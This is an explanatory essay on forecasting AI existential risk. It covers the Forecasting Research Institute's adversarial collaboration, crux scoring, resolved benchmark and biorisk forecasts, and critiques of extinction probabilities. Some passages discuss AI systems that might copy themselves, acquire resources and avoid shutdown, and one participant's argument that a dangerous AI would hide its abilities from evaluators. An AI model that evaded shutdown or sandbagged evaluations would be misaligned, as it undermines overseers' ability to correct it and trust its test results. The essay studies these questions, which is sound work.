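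This produced about 250 ideas, including those from the organisers. Every two weeks, the organisers turned about 11 of the best into precise questions, and participants spent up to ten minutes on each. Four questions received about an hour of each person's time. For every question, participants gave the probability of the event and the probability of an existential catastrophe if the event happened.

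The participants never drew a shared diagram or agreed on a set of premises, and they didn't say what they would believe if several of the events happened together. The project therefore tested the search for cruxes but not the explicit risk models that builders say are good for finding them. It also had no comparison group that spent eight weeks in ordinary discussion.

The collaboration did provide good evidence that the two sides weren't simply misunderstanding each other. At the end, everyone listed the three best arguments on each side, and each group's list of the other's arguments mostly matched the other group's own. For example, both groups said the sceptics' case rested on how hard it is to kill everyone and on the lack of real examples.

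A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the sceptics' account of the concerned view omitted the first argument on the concerned group's list, that humanity will survive only if many things go right. Only one concerned participant seems to have put this argument in the final survey, so the sceptics may have left it out because they had rarely heard it. The omission is still notable because the argument reverses the sceptics' favourite one, that extinction requires many things to go wrong.

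### Who moved, and why

The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Each group had 11 people, so each median was one person's forecast. The same concerned participant was at the median before and after, and said they had lowered their forecast because people had taken the risk more seriously in recent months than expected. The sceptic who ended at 0.12% had started at 0.1%. This person had become less sure how AI would develop and thought people might come to rely on it too much to restrict it.

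GPT-4 had only just come out, and during the project many leading figures in AI signed a public statement about the danger. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them:

| Before | After | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 55% | Discussion and forecasting made it seem likelier that AI could take over without causing extinction |
| 60% | 30% | Growing public concern made a slowdown more likely |
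| 25% | 20% | People were taking the risk more seriously than expected |
| 22.9% | 17.5% | Humans' record of wiping out related species was less bleak than the participant had thought |
| 21% | 18% | The participant hadn't properly considered regulation before |
| 4% | 2.4% | None |

Three of the six pointed to how governments and the public were responding or might respond. Nobody in the table said a sceptic had persuaded them that AI was less dangerous, although the first person said the discussions had changed their mind about what would follow a takeover.

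Of the eleven sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one corrected a typing error, and one made no change. One sceptic raised a forecast after rereading the definition of a collapse. Another cut theirs sharply, then doubled the lower figure because most people's forecasts were higher, citing the "wisdom of the crowds".

A third participant started with a forecast of one in 100 million. On a call, this person guessed that there was a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change that forecast, almost certainly upwards, and then realised that it must already be too low. The participant's final forecast was one in a million. Carlsmith had raised his own estimate for a similar reason.

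Two sceptics lowered their forecasts after doing calculations. One answered a series of questions based on Carlsmith's premises, got a probability about a hundredth of their existing forecast, and then lowered that forecast from 0.2% to 0.1%. The other went from 1.5% to 1% to be consistent with their answer to another question. These are the clearest cases of explicit calculation changing someone's mind during the project, and both sceptics moved further from the other side.

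So arguments had some effect, but it was small and didn't always bring people closer. Scholars report more movement from adversarial collaborations in general. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed 29 of them on whether their own collaboration had changed anyone's beliefs. About 34% said it had, 24% said it hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. But some of those scholars had new evidence to react to because they had run new studies with their opponents, while the participants in the AI project mostly had each other's opinions and the news.

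The audience that Kestin and Soares polled changed its views much more, except for its self-described experts. The 22 participants were more like those experts, since all of them had thought about the question and most had already defended an answer.

### Would the answer bring two people together?

VOI measures how far an answer would move one person. To find out whether it would move two people closer together, Rosenberg and colleagues used the value of discrimination, or VOD. It starts from a measure of how much two people disagree now. This is what the first person would gain in forecasting score by adopting the second's view if the second is right, plus what the second would gain by adopting the first's view if the first is right. For probabilities a and b, the sum simplifies to:

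D = (a − b) × [log(a/(1 − a)) − log(b/(1 − b))]

The first factor is the gap in percentage points. The second is the gap in log odds, which for small probabilities is close to the logarithm of the ratio between them. For Ann and Bob, whose gap could shrink in points while it grew as a ratio, D combines the two. VOD is how much D is expected to fall once the answer to a question c is known:

VOD = D now − [p × D if c happens + (1 − p) × D if it doesn't]

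Here p is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for c, calculated from the geometric mean of their odds. If VOD is positive, c is a convergent crux, and the two people should disagree less once they know the answer; if VOD is negative, c is a divergent crux, and they should disagree more. The best possible question would end the disagreement, so the maximum VOD is the present D, and dividing VOD by D gives its percent of maximum.

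The best convergent crux was whether, by the end of 2030, the evaluation group METR or a similar project would conclude that leading AI systems can make effective plans to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off when operating "in the wild". Counting both its ten-minute and one-hour versions, this question was the strongest for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The next best question was strongest for only seven pairs.

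Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it using the pair with the median result, a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael. The last row uses base-10 logarithms.

| | Now | If evaluators find the abilities | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |
| D | 0.493 | 0.696 | 0.401 |

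Blake puts the chance that evaluators will find these abilities at 15% and Yael puts it at 31.5%, so p is about 22%. D should therefore fall from 0.493 to 0.466, which removes 5.35% of the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues take 5.35% off the 22.7-point gap and describe it as narrowing to 21.48 points. Averaging the gaps in the table directly gives about 21.7.

If evaluators find the abilities, both people become more worried, but Yael's forecast rises much more, so they end up further apart. All the expected convergence comes from the case where evaluators find nothing and Yael is partly reassured.

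The result also depends on whose probability you use. With Yael's 31.5%, D shouldn't fall at all, because Yael's two conditional forecasts average to the present 22.9%. A consistent forecaster can't expect their own forecast to fall on average. With Blake's 15%, D should fall by nearly 10%, because Blake thinks Yael is more likely to be reassured than Yael does. The figure of about 5% is a compromise between Blake, who expects the gap to shrink, and Yael, who expects it to stay the same. Finding this crux didn't bring them closer, but it did give them a question they could bet on.

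The same reasoning helps explain the strongest divergent crux, which was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their estimate of the risk had halved. Riley, a concerned participant who puts the risk at 30%, would go down to 15% if they did and up to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic who puts it at one in a billion, wouldn't change her estimate in either case. Riley gives the event a 20% chance and Claire 1%. If Claire is right about how unlikely it is, Riley will probably end up more worried, so the gap between them should grow. For this pair, the expected disagreement rises by about 10%.

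If the concerned person thinks an event is more likely than the sceptic does, a question about it tends to be convergent when the event is bad news and divergent when it is good news. The other leading divergent cruxes for 2030 included new AI policies, a six-month pause in AI research and a theoretical solution to alignment.

### Do people know what would move them?

All of these calculations rely on people predicting their own reactions. The language models that Reber and colleagues tested were poor at this, and the adversarial collaboration provides some evidence about whether people do better.

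One question was whether the United States would adopt a set of proposed AI safety policies by 2030. The concerned group's median risk estimate was 20% if it did and about 23% if it didn't, which suggests they thought the policies would make little difference. Yet within two months, one of them had lowered their forecast from 60% to 30%, mainly because public opinion had shifted and a slowdown seemed more likely. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that these results look inconsistent.

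Another question was about escalating warning shots, meaning two AI disasters within three years, the second far larger than the first. When concerned participants spent up to ten minutes on it, their median estimate of the risk if these disasters happened was 37%, above their starting median of 25%. When they spent about an hour on it, the median was 17%, so the disasters now lowered their estimate instead of raising it. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%.

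People on the same side also read the same evidence in opposite ways. Most participants thought it would be bad news if evaluators found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. But that finding would lower the risk estimate of Ume, a concerned participant, from 60% to 3%. Ume argued that a dangerous AI clever enough to pass such a test would probably hide its abilities, so one that showed them and did no harm would most likely be safe.

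Participants disagreed even more about what it would mean for the risk if the world economy grew by over 15% in a single year by 2070. Ten thought this would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely and four saw no effect. Vincent, in the concerned group, thought such growth would mean that very powerful AI existed, and gave a 60% risk if it happened and 14% if it didn't. Stella, in the same group, gave 1% if it happened and 20% if it didn't. The question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so she took such growth as a sign that people had learned to control powerful systems. These answers suggest that economists and AI researchers, who often argue about how likely such growth is, wouldn't learn how worried to be by settling that question.

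### Each camp trusts its own people

The two groups would learn most from different questions. The table gives each group's median POM VOI for six questions about events by 2030. POM VOI is the share of a person's uncertainty that they expect an answer to remove.

| Question | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 2.43% | 0.00% |
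| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| Experts agree that someone has solved alignment in principle | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| Evaluators find AI that can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.00% | 0.45% |

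Rosenberg and colleagues say that the groups' top cruxes don't overlap, except that each group would follow its own peers. This is true if you rank the questions by unadjusted VOI. On the percentage measure, the question about evaluators ranks second for the sceptics and is also among the best for the concerned group. But the sceptics' score for it was only 0.05% when they had ten minutes, and resampling the data showed that much of the ranking below each group's top few questions could be chance.

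The sceptics' best question was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and the concerned group's was whether alignment researchers would become less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think conformity mostly doesn't explain why these questions were useful. If people whose reasoning you trust change their minds by 2030, they have probably seen evidence that would convince you too. But the median sceptic would learn nothing if alignment researchers changed their minds. One sceptic explained that those researchers seem to think very differently, so if they aren't convincing now, there is no obvious reason to follow them later.

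A question like this can score well as a crux without revealing much about the disagreement. If we learn that a superforecaster would follow other superforecasters, we still don't know what would persuade any of them. The answer does suggest that the two camps disagree about whom to believe, and arguments about AI alone wouldn't settle that.

The project was more useful for ruling out supposed cruxes. The answers to six questions wouldn't have changed the median participant's estimate of existential risk in either group. These questions included whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year, whether the government would require testing of AI systems before release, and whether AI would become a partisan issue.

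Some questions may have scored zero because they were badly worded. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and protect themselves, an idea known as instrumental convergence. But a question about whether researchers would publish at least four examples of this scored zero, partly because some participants thought such examples would be easy to produce.

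### Agreement over a thousand years

One of the most informative parts of the project was a survey that a participant suggested. It asked how likely AI was, over the next thousand years, to cause extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in human well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale. The median country scored about 5.7 at the time. The figures are median estimates of the chance that at least one of these outcomes happens in each period.

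| | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies about a 40% chance of a bad outcome for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics, which is close for groups chosen because they disagreed. They differ mainly about when a bad outcome would happen. Both groups also expect powerful AI by 2100, with the median sceptic giving it a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. The survey defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of mental work.

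The two groups disagreed about what would happen next. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics argued that AI might still be bad at a few essential tasks, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that people might choose not to use the most powerful systems widely. They gave the last of these a 20% chance by 2100, compared with the concerned group's 4%. The superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's premises showed a similar pattern.

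However, the two groups may be predicting different outcomes even where their probabilities over a thousand years agree. The survey also asked separately about each outcome before 2100. Adding up the medians, which is only a rough guide, gives about 8% for the concerned group and 7.5% for the sceptics for bad outcomes short of extinction, and 15.5% and less than 0.1% for extinction. So the groups roughly agreed about lesser disasters this century, and nearly all of their disagreement was about extinction. For the centuries after 2100, the survey asked only about all the bad outcomes combined. The sceptics' probabilities for that period might therefore mostly reflect misery or a smaller population, and the two groups could still disagree enormously about whether AI will ever wipe out humanity.

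Even so, the survey located the disagreement more precisely than the search for short-term cruxes did. Both sides divided their probabilities among the same list of possible futures, which was closer to building an explicit risk model than anything else they did together.

### Long arguments and long odds

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that part of the disagreement wasn't about AI. The sceptics generally assumed that the world changes slowly and that theories about the future rarely prove correct. The concerned group gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, and often started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived.

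Teshi, a concerned participant, thought the two groups also differed in the way Soares had described when he objected to Carlsmith's six premises. The sceptics multiply the probabilities of what must go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group multiplies the probabilities of what must go right for it to survive. Two people who each build a model in their preferred form could therefore both become more confident.

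Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disputed whether this was a real difference in worldview. One objected that nobody knew whether the concerned participants trusted long arguments in general or only about AI, which might be special pleading. Another suggested that the difference came from the positions the two sides had to defend. Sceptics can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, while anyone who expects a break with the past needs an argument with several steps to explain why.

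The first explanation would count against the concerned group more than the second, but a commenter replied that their argument is still weak under the second. The commenter said that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and that this one had failed to persuade the superforecasters, who were chosen for their good forecasting records. The commenter would have concluded differently if they had raised their estimates to even 1% or 2%. But the superforecasters' records come mostly from questions about the next couple of years, and Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over many decades. They suggest studying whether the two groups would treat long arguments the same way in other debates, and whether people who trust such arguments make better or worse forecasts.

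## What forecasters did when predictions and cruxes resolved

Testing whether people update as they predicted requires asking them again after a crux resolves. The Forecasting Research Institute's best cruxes have deadlines of 2030 or later, but some of its other questions, from the 2022 persuasion tournament and a study of AI and biological weapons, have already resolved.

### The tournament's first answers

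By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results. Three are scores on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems achieved this in July 2025.

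| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The last column shows, as a ratio, how strongly each result favours the experts' view of the pace of AI. If the four results were independent, you could multiply the ratios, and someone who had trusted both groups equally would now favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the same improvements in language models probably explain most of the results. If all four count as a single piece of evidence, the ratio is only between 2 and 4.

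The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and green technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology.

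Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to be statistically significant. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, but there was no sign that even the median was more accurate than extending the trend.

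The institute had hoped that short-range accuracy would help people decide whose long-range forecasts to trust, but it found no correlation between participants' accuracy and their views on any of the long-term risks. This is less surprising if the accuracy score covers all 38 questions, as it seems to, because poor forecasts about hydrogen could offset accurate ones about AI. A score based only on the AI questions would be a fairer test of whose AI forecasts to trust, but it would depend on very few results, most of them closely related.

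### Whether the surprise changed views of the risk

After the tournament, Morris and the institute described a plan to ask participants to update their long-range forecasts once the short-range questions had answers. The updates would show, for example, whether someone who had underestimated spending on AI research became more worried about AI. The 2025 results don't include any revised forecasts, so we don't know whether the superforecasters who thought the Olympiad result unlikely now consider AI more dangerous.

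The two groups might have good reasons not to converge. Morris acknowledged that they had agreed on many of the short-range questions while disagreeing strongly about the existential risks those questions were supposed to help predict. Learning the answer to a question they agreed on gives neither group a reason to move towards the other's view.

The groups did disagree about the four AI results, but a sceptic's low estimate may not depend much on how fast AI improves. In the adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic gave a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100 and ended with a 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe. If someone with those two figures became certain that powerful AI was coming by 2100, and changed nothing else, their estimate would rise only to 0.13%. A larger change would have to come from some other belief, such as that earlier AI leaves people less time to prepare and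 more years before 2100 in which something could go wrong.

A sceptic could also argue that a method that keeps underestimating AI progress might underestimate the danger too. This argument is stronger if the errors continue after people have learned about them, as some did. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt found that forecasters on the site Hypermind had underestimated scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks for the second year running. At one point their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining the advances in two existing models would give 74.2%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that machine learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters still underestimated progress.

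The pattern seems to have lasted. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18.

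This suggests that seeing one surprising result isn't enough to fix even near-term forecasts, which get quick, clear feedback that extinction forecasts don't. It doesn't prove that superforecasters ignored their earlier mistakes, because different people made these forecasts, and someone who fully corrects for last year's error will still be too low if progress speeds up.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends more tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with a record of each forecaster's accuracy. These would show who is good at predicting milestones but, judging by the 2022 tournament, might not help readers decide whose view of 2100 to believe.

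### A condition that came true early

The study of biological weapons comes closer to testing a crux, because participants said in advance how much a particular result would change their forecast. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (July 2025), the institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change in 13 scenarios about what language models could do.

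In one scenario, an AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test by early 2026. The test asks how to fix problems in complicated laboratory procedures. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

| Scenario | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
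| AI matches the best team of virologists on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row would require AI companies to keep their most advanced models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. They would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen their customers and orders. Together these measures removed about nine-tenths of the added risk. Superforecasters and experts gave similar answers to the capability scenarios, so they disagreed much less here than about extinction.

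Most participants didn't expect an AI to match the virologists on the test until after 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The institute checked this with SecureBio, which helped make the test.

Once the condition was met, a forecaster who had given a baseline of 0.3% and a conditional forecast of 1.5% should have moved to 1.5% or explained why not. To be consistent, they could have given the condition at most a 20% chance, because a higher chance would by itself contribute more than 0.3% (0.2 × 1.5%) to the baseline. So they gave the 0.3% forecast when the condition seemed unlikely, and it was out of date once the condition was met.

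The institute doesn't seem to have published a new forecast from the same 68 people. The nearest evidence is a later survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, which Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. This group's first median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%. The researchers ran the survey after August 2025, when o3 had already met the condition. Their question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, which could only make the event more likely. At least three-quarters of the group put the risk at 1% or lower.

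Parry and colleagues don't make this comparison, which is weak because the sample and wording were different. Individual answers also varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 0.005% to 1%. Still, the comparison shows no sign of the fivefold increase that the earlier answers implied.

Some people may not have heard about o3's result, and others may have decided that the test mattered less than they had thought. Disagreement about whether the condition had been met probably isn't the reason, since a score on a fixed test leaves little room for argument. There is more room in another of the 13 scenarios, about long written answers on making biological weapons, which the institute says AI has only "likely" met.

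Forecasters may also have imagined a different world when they answered the hypothetical question. Someone who expected AI to match the best virologists in the 2030s may have assumed that other AI abilities would have advanced by then too, such as guiding a beginner through every step. Those abilities didn't necessarily exist when o3 passed the test in 2025, so a conditional forecast of 1.5% could have been reasonable for the imagined world but too high for the real one.

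### A trial with beginners

The main task of Parry's group was to predict the results of a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. In the trial, 153 novices had eight weeks in a laboratory with very little instruction. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had language models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. The main measure was how many people completed three tasks needed to reconstruct a virus: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless type of virus.

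| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone's median | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Nearly everyone had expected the models to help, but the trial found no significant difference. The 153 participants were split about evenly, so the percentages correspond to roughly five successes in one group and four in the other. The trial therefore can't rule out a modest benefit, and it didn't test the much stronger models released since. But success with language models was far rarer than forecasters had expected. Their overall median of 27% implied about 20 successes, and the virologists' 40% implied about 30.

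Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters gave new forecasts, knowing the result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The direction of the change fits what people said when Parry and colleagues asked about a repeat of the trial in 2026. Their median estimate of the risk was 0.3% if 5% of novices with language models succeeded, and 0.7% if 25% did. By those figures, someone who had expected about 27% to succeed and learned that 5% did should have cut their risk estimate by more than half, but the actual median fell by a third. The two reductions aren't strictly comparable because the hypothetical trial used newer models, but forecasters seem to have moved in the right direction and perhaps not far enough.

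There is some reason to doubt that the trial's result caused the change. People who had predicted the trial well had less to learn from it, so they should have changed their estimates less. But six of the 15 most accurate forecasters (40%) lowered their estimates, the same share as in the whole group. The median for these 15 fell from 0.18% to 0.10%, a larger proportional drop than the whole group's. They may still have been surprised by the result, since they were accurate only relative to the others. But participants had also seen one another's forecasts by then, and Parry and colleagues think this helped bring the answers closer together. A comparison group that saw the forecasts but not the trial's result would have separated the two effects.

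The superforecasters' caution about AI led to better forecasts here than it had on the tournament's benchmarks. Of the three groups, they predicted the trial's results best and the virologists did worst, although with groups this small the differences weren't statistically significant. A sceptic could fairly say that AI has been doing better than expected on tests and worse than expected at helping people with laboratory work. If so, leaving the 0.3% unchanged after o3's test score may have been better judgment than following the conditional forecast. The trial can't settle that, because a person with some training might get much more from the same model than a novice does.

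### The cruxes due in 2030

The adversarial collaboration's best convergent crux resolves "yes" only if METR or a similar group concludes that leading AI systems can plan effectively to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off, all outside a controlled test. That answer is less clear-cut than a test score.

Many evaluations and incidents are relevant to this question but don't answer it. A laboratory test might find that a model can copy itself to another machine, but only with the machine's defences turned off. If agents break out of a test and get into another organisation's computers, that is strong evidence about acquiring resources in the real world, but not about whether they could keep running once people tried to shut them down. An evaluator could describe such an incident in detail without stating the general conclusion that the question requires.

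Two people could therefore agree about everything that happened but disagree about whether the crux had resolved. One might say that METR's findings amount to a "yes", and the other that METR never said so. That would be a dispute about wording. If both accept that the answer is "yes" and one still doesn't change their forecast, then either they mispredicted their own reaction or they have since found a reason to reject that prediction. To tell these cases apart, the institute would have to ask separately whether the event has happened and what the person now thinks the risk is.

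People can also react before a question formally resolves. Someone who would become more worried after a finding by METR should already be a little more worried after an incident that makes the finding more likely. Most of the change may happen before the official answer arrives, as it did in the market on the stolen Louvre jewels.

This convergent crux can resolve "yes" at any time, but it can't resolve "no" before the end of 2030. Any early resolution would therefore be a "yes", which would widen the disagreement between Blake and Yael, the sceptic and the concerned participant with the median result, while a "no" would narrow it.

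Without a "yes", they should converge slowly as the deadline gets closer, but the change would be hard to see. Suppose Yael had spread the 31.5% chance of a "yes" evenly from mid-2023 to the end of 2030. If there were still no "yes" at the end of 2026, Yael's estimate of the risk should have fallen from 22.9% to about 21.6%. Of the six concerned participants who changed their forecasts during the eight-week project, five moved by at least three points, so a new survey of one person couldn't distinguish a 1.3-point change from ordinary wavering.

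The institute doesn't seem to have published new forecasts from the 22 participants or from the experts in the conditional trees study. In August 2024, McCaslin and colleagues did open their ultimate question to the public on Metaculus, along with four leading indicators and four conditional pairs. A conditional pair consists of two forecasts of extinction risk, one if the indicator happens and one if it doesn't. When an indicator resolves, anyone can compare the forecast for the outcome that occurred with the Metaculus crowd's later forecast. However, the crowd will have changed by then, and its members aren't the people whose disagreement the indicators came from.

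Some of the indicators are more open to dispute than others. The superforecasters' favourite requires AI systems to kill more than a million people, and nothing close to that has happened. But it also requires a panel to judge that the world's response was ineffectual, which people could dispute even after such a disaster. The question about extinction-level pathogens depends on what experts think. So does one of the tournament's own questions for 2030, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Growth in deep learning revenue should be easier to settle, if people agree on which sales count.

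The Forecasting Research Institute's newer estimates of AI risk come from other forecasters. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites experts who thought there was a 0.3% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. It also introduces a dashboard of AI models' forecasts of catastrophic risks. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the models run every week and also estimate how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected.

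This makes it easy to check whether a conditional forecast predicts a later update, because a model can answer the same questions every week. The check works only if the same model answers both times, since a newer one might give a different forecast from the same news. The check also can't show whether Blake or Yael would update as they predicted.

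## The charge that models launder intuitions

Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so readers have to judge it by what it is based on. In their July 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such forecasts are based on guesswork. Its subtitle is "How speculation gets laundered through pseudo-quantification".

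The charge of laundering can mean several things, and a reply to one may not answer the others. A calculated result may look better supported than the guesses that went into it. A modeler's choice of structure may partly determine the answer. Reporting a single number can hide how little the modeler knows.

### What a probability can rest on

Narayanan and Kapoor say that a forecaster has only three known ways to convince a sceptic. The most familiar is induction from past events, as when an insurer estimates your chance of a crash from the records of similar drivers. Deciding which drivers count as similar takes judgment, but the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For extinction from AI, people have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from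 any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Forecasters can also deduce a probability from a theory they trust. In one Sherlock Holmes story, Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel inside one of them. The essay's real-world example is asteroid impacts. Scientists have observed thousands of small ones, so they can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and they can use data from nuclear tests to help calculate how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. No equivalent theory exists for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the brain, but that assumption is far shakier and has no bearing on whether people would lose control.

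That leaves subjective judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the reasons that forecasters gave in the 2022 persuasion tournament and found speculation rather than quantitative models. One idea was that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wipe out humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they don't think it makes a forecaster's hunch more credible than anyone else's.

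Even good data may not make extinction estimates much more certain. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses a catalogue of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which the death tolls follow a clear statistical pattern. Extending the pattern to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next 50 years. But the observed pattern covers about three orders of magnitude, and titotal had to extend it by seven more. If the trend line curved down very slightly, the estimate could be a thousand times lower.

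### Small probabilities are very easy to push around

The clearest evidence that these guesses are unstable comes from a Forecasting Research Institute survey that titotal quotes. The institute asked college graduates for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, it first gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median was then 1 in 30 million, or 600,000 times lower.

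titotal blames anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever numbers are already in mind. Percentages bring to mind numbers between 1 and 100, while odds bring to mind lotteries. People who have thought about AI for years are probably steadier than the public, but Carlsmith's own estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood.

A wish to seem humble can also inflate an estimate. titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a huge eruption in the next 50 years. Ed knows nothing about volcanoes, feels that 99% confidence in safety would be arrogant, and answers 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed's answer is about 700 times too high.

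The product of several guesses is usually less reliable than any one of them, even when the arithmetic is correct. If each of six premises is typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 5.5. This is the strongest evidence for the complaint that a model makes guesses look better than they are.

### Would a good track record help?

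A forecaster who can't explain an estimate might still ask you to trust it because their other forecasts were accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that such a track record doesn't justify trusting estimates of very unlikely disasters.

Suppose two people, F and G, forecast events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F knows every true probability and reports it. G knows them too but never reports less than 1%, so when the true chance is one in a million, G's forecast is 10,000 times too high. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F and G would each have to make about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, each would have to make about a trillion.

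These numbers are so large because G's habit affects only one forecast in a hundred, and even then it barely lowers G's score. If an event almost never happens, a forecast of 1% scores nearly as well as a forecast of 0.01%. With a floor of ε, F's average advantage in logarithmic score is about ε²/4 per question, which is 0.000025 when ε is 1%. Luck affects scores far more. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so luck typically shifts an average over N questions by about √(0.1/N). For that to fall below 0.000025, N has to be more than a hundred million.

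However, this assumes that F and G forecast different events, so that each has their own luck. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck affects both equally and cancels out. About 100,000 questions would then be enough, and only the 1,000 or so with true probabilities below 1% would matter. G would expect about ten of those 1,000 events to happen, but only about five would.

So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call this kind of overestimation "empirically undetectable", because a contest of unlikely events could detect it. But it would show only that G exaggerates the chance of, say, coups and earthquakes. To conclude that G also exaggerates the danger from AI, you would have to assume that the two kinds of forecast are alike, which is the original problem with induction.

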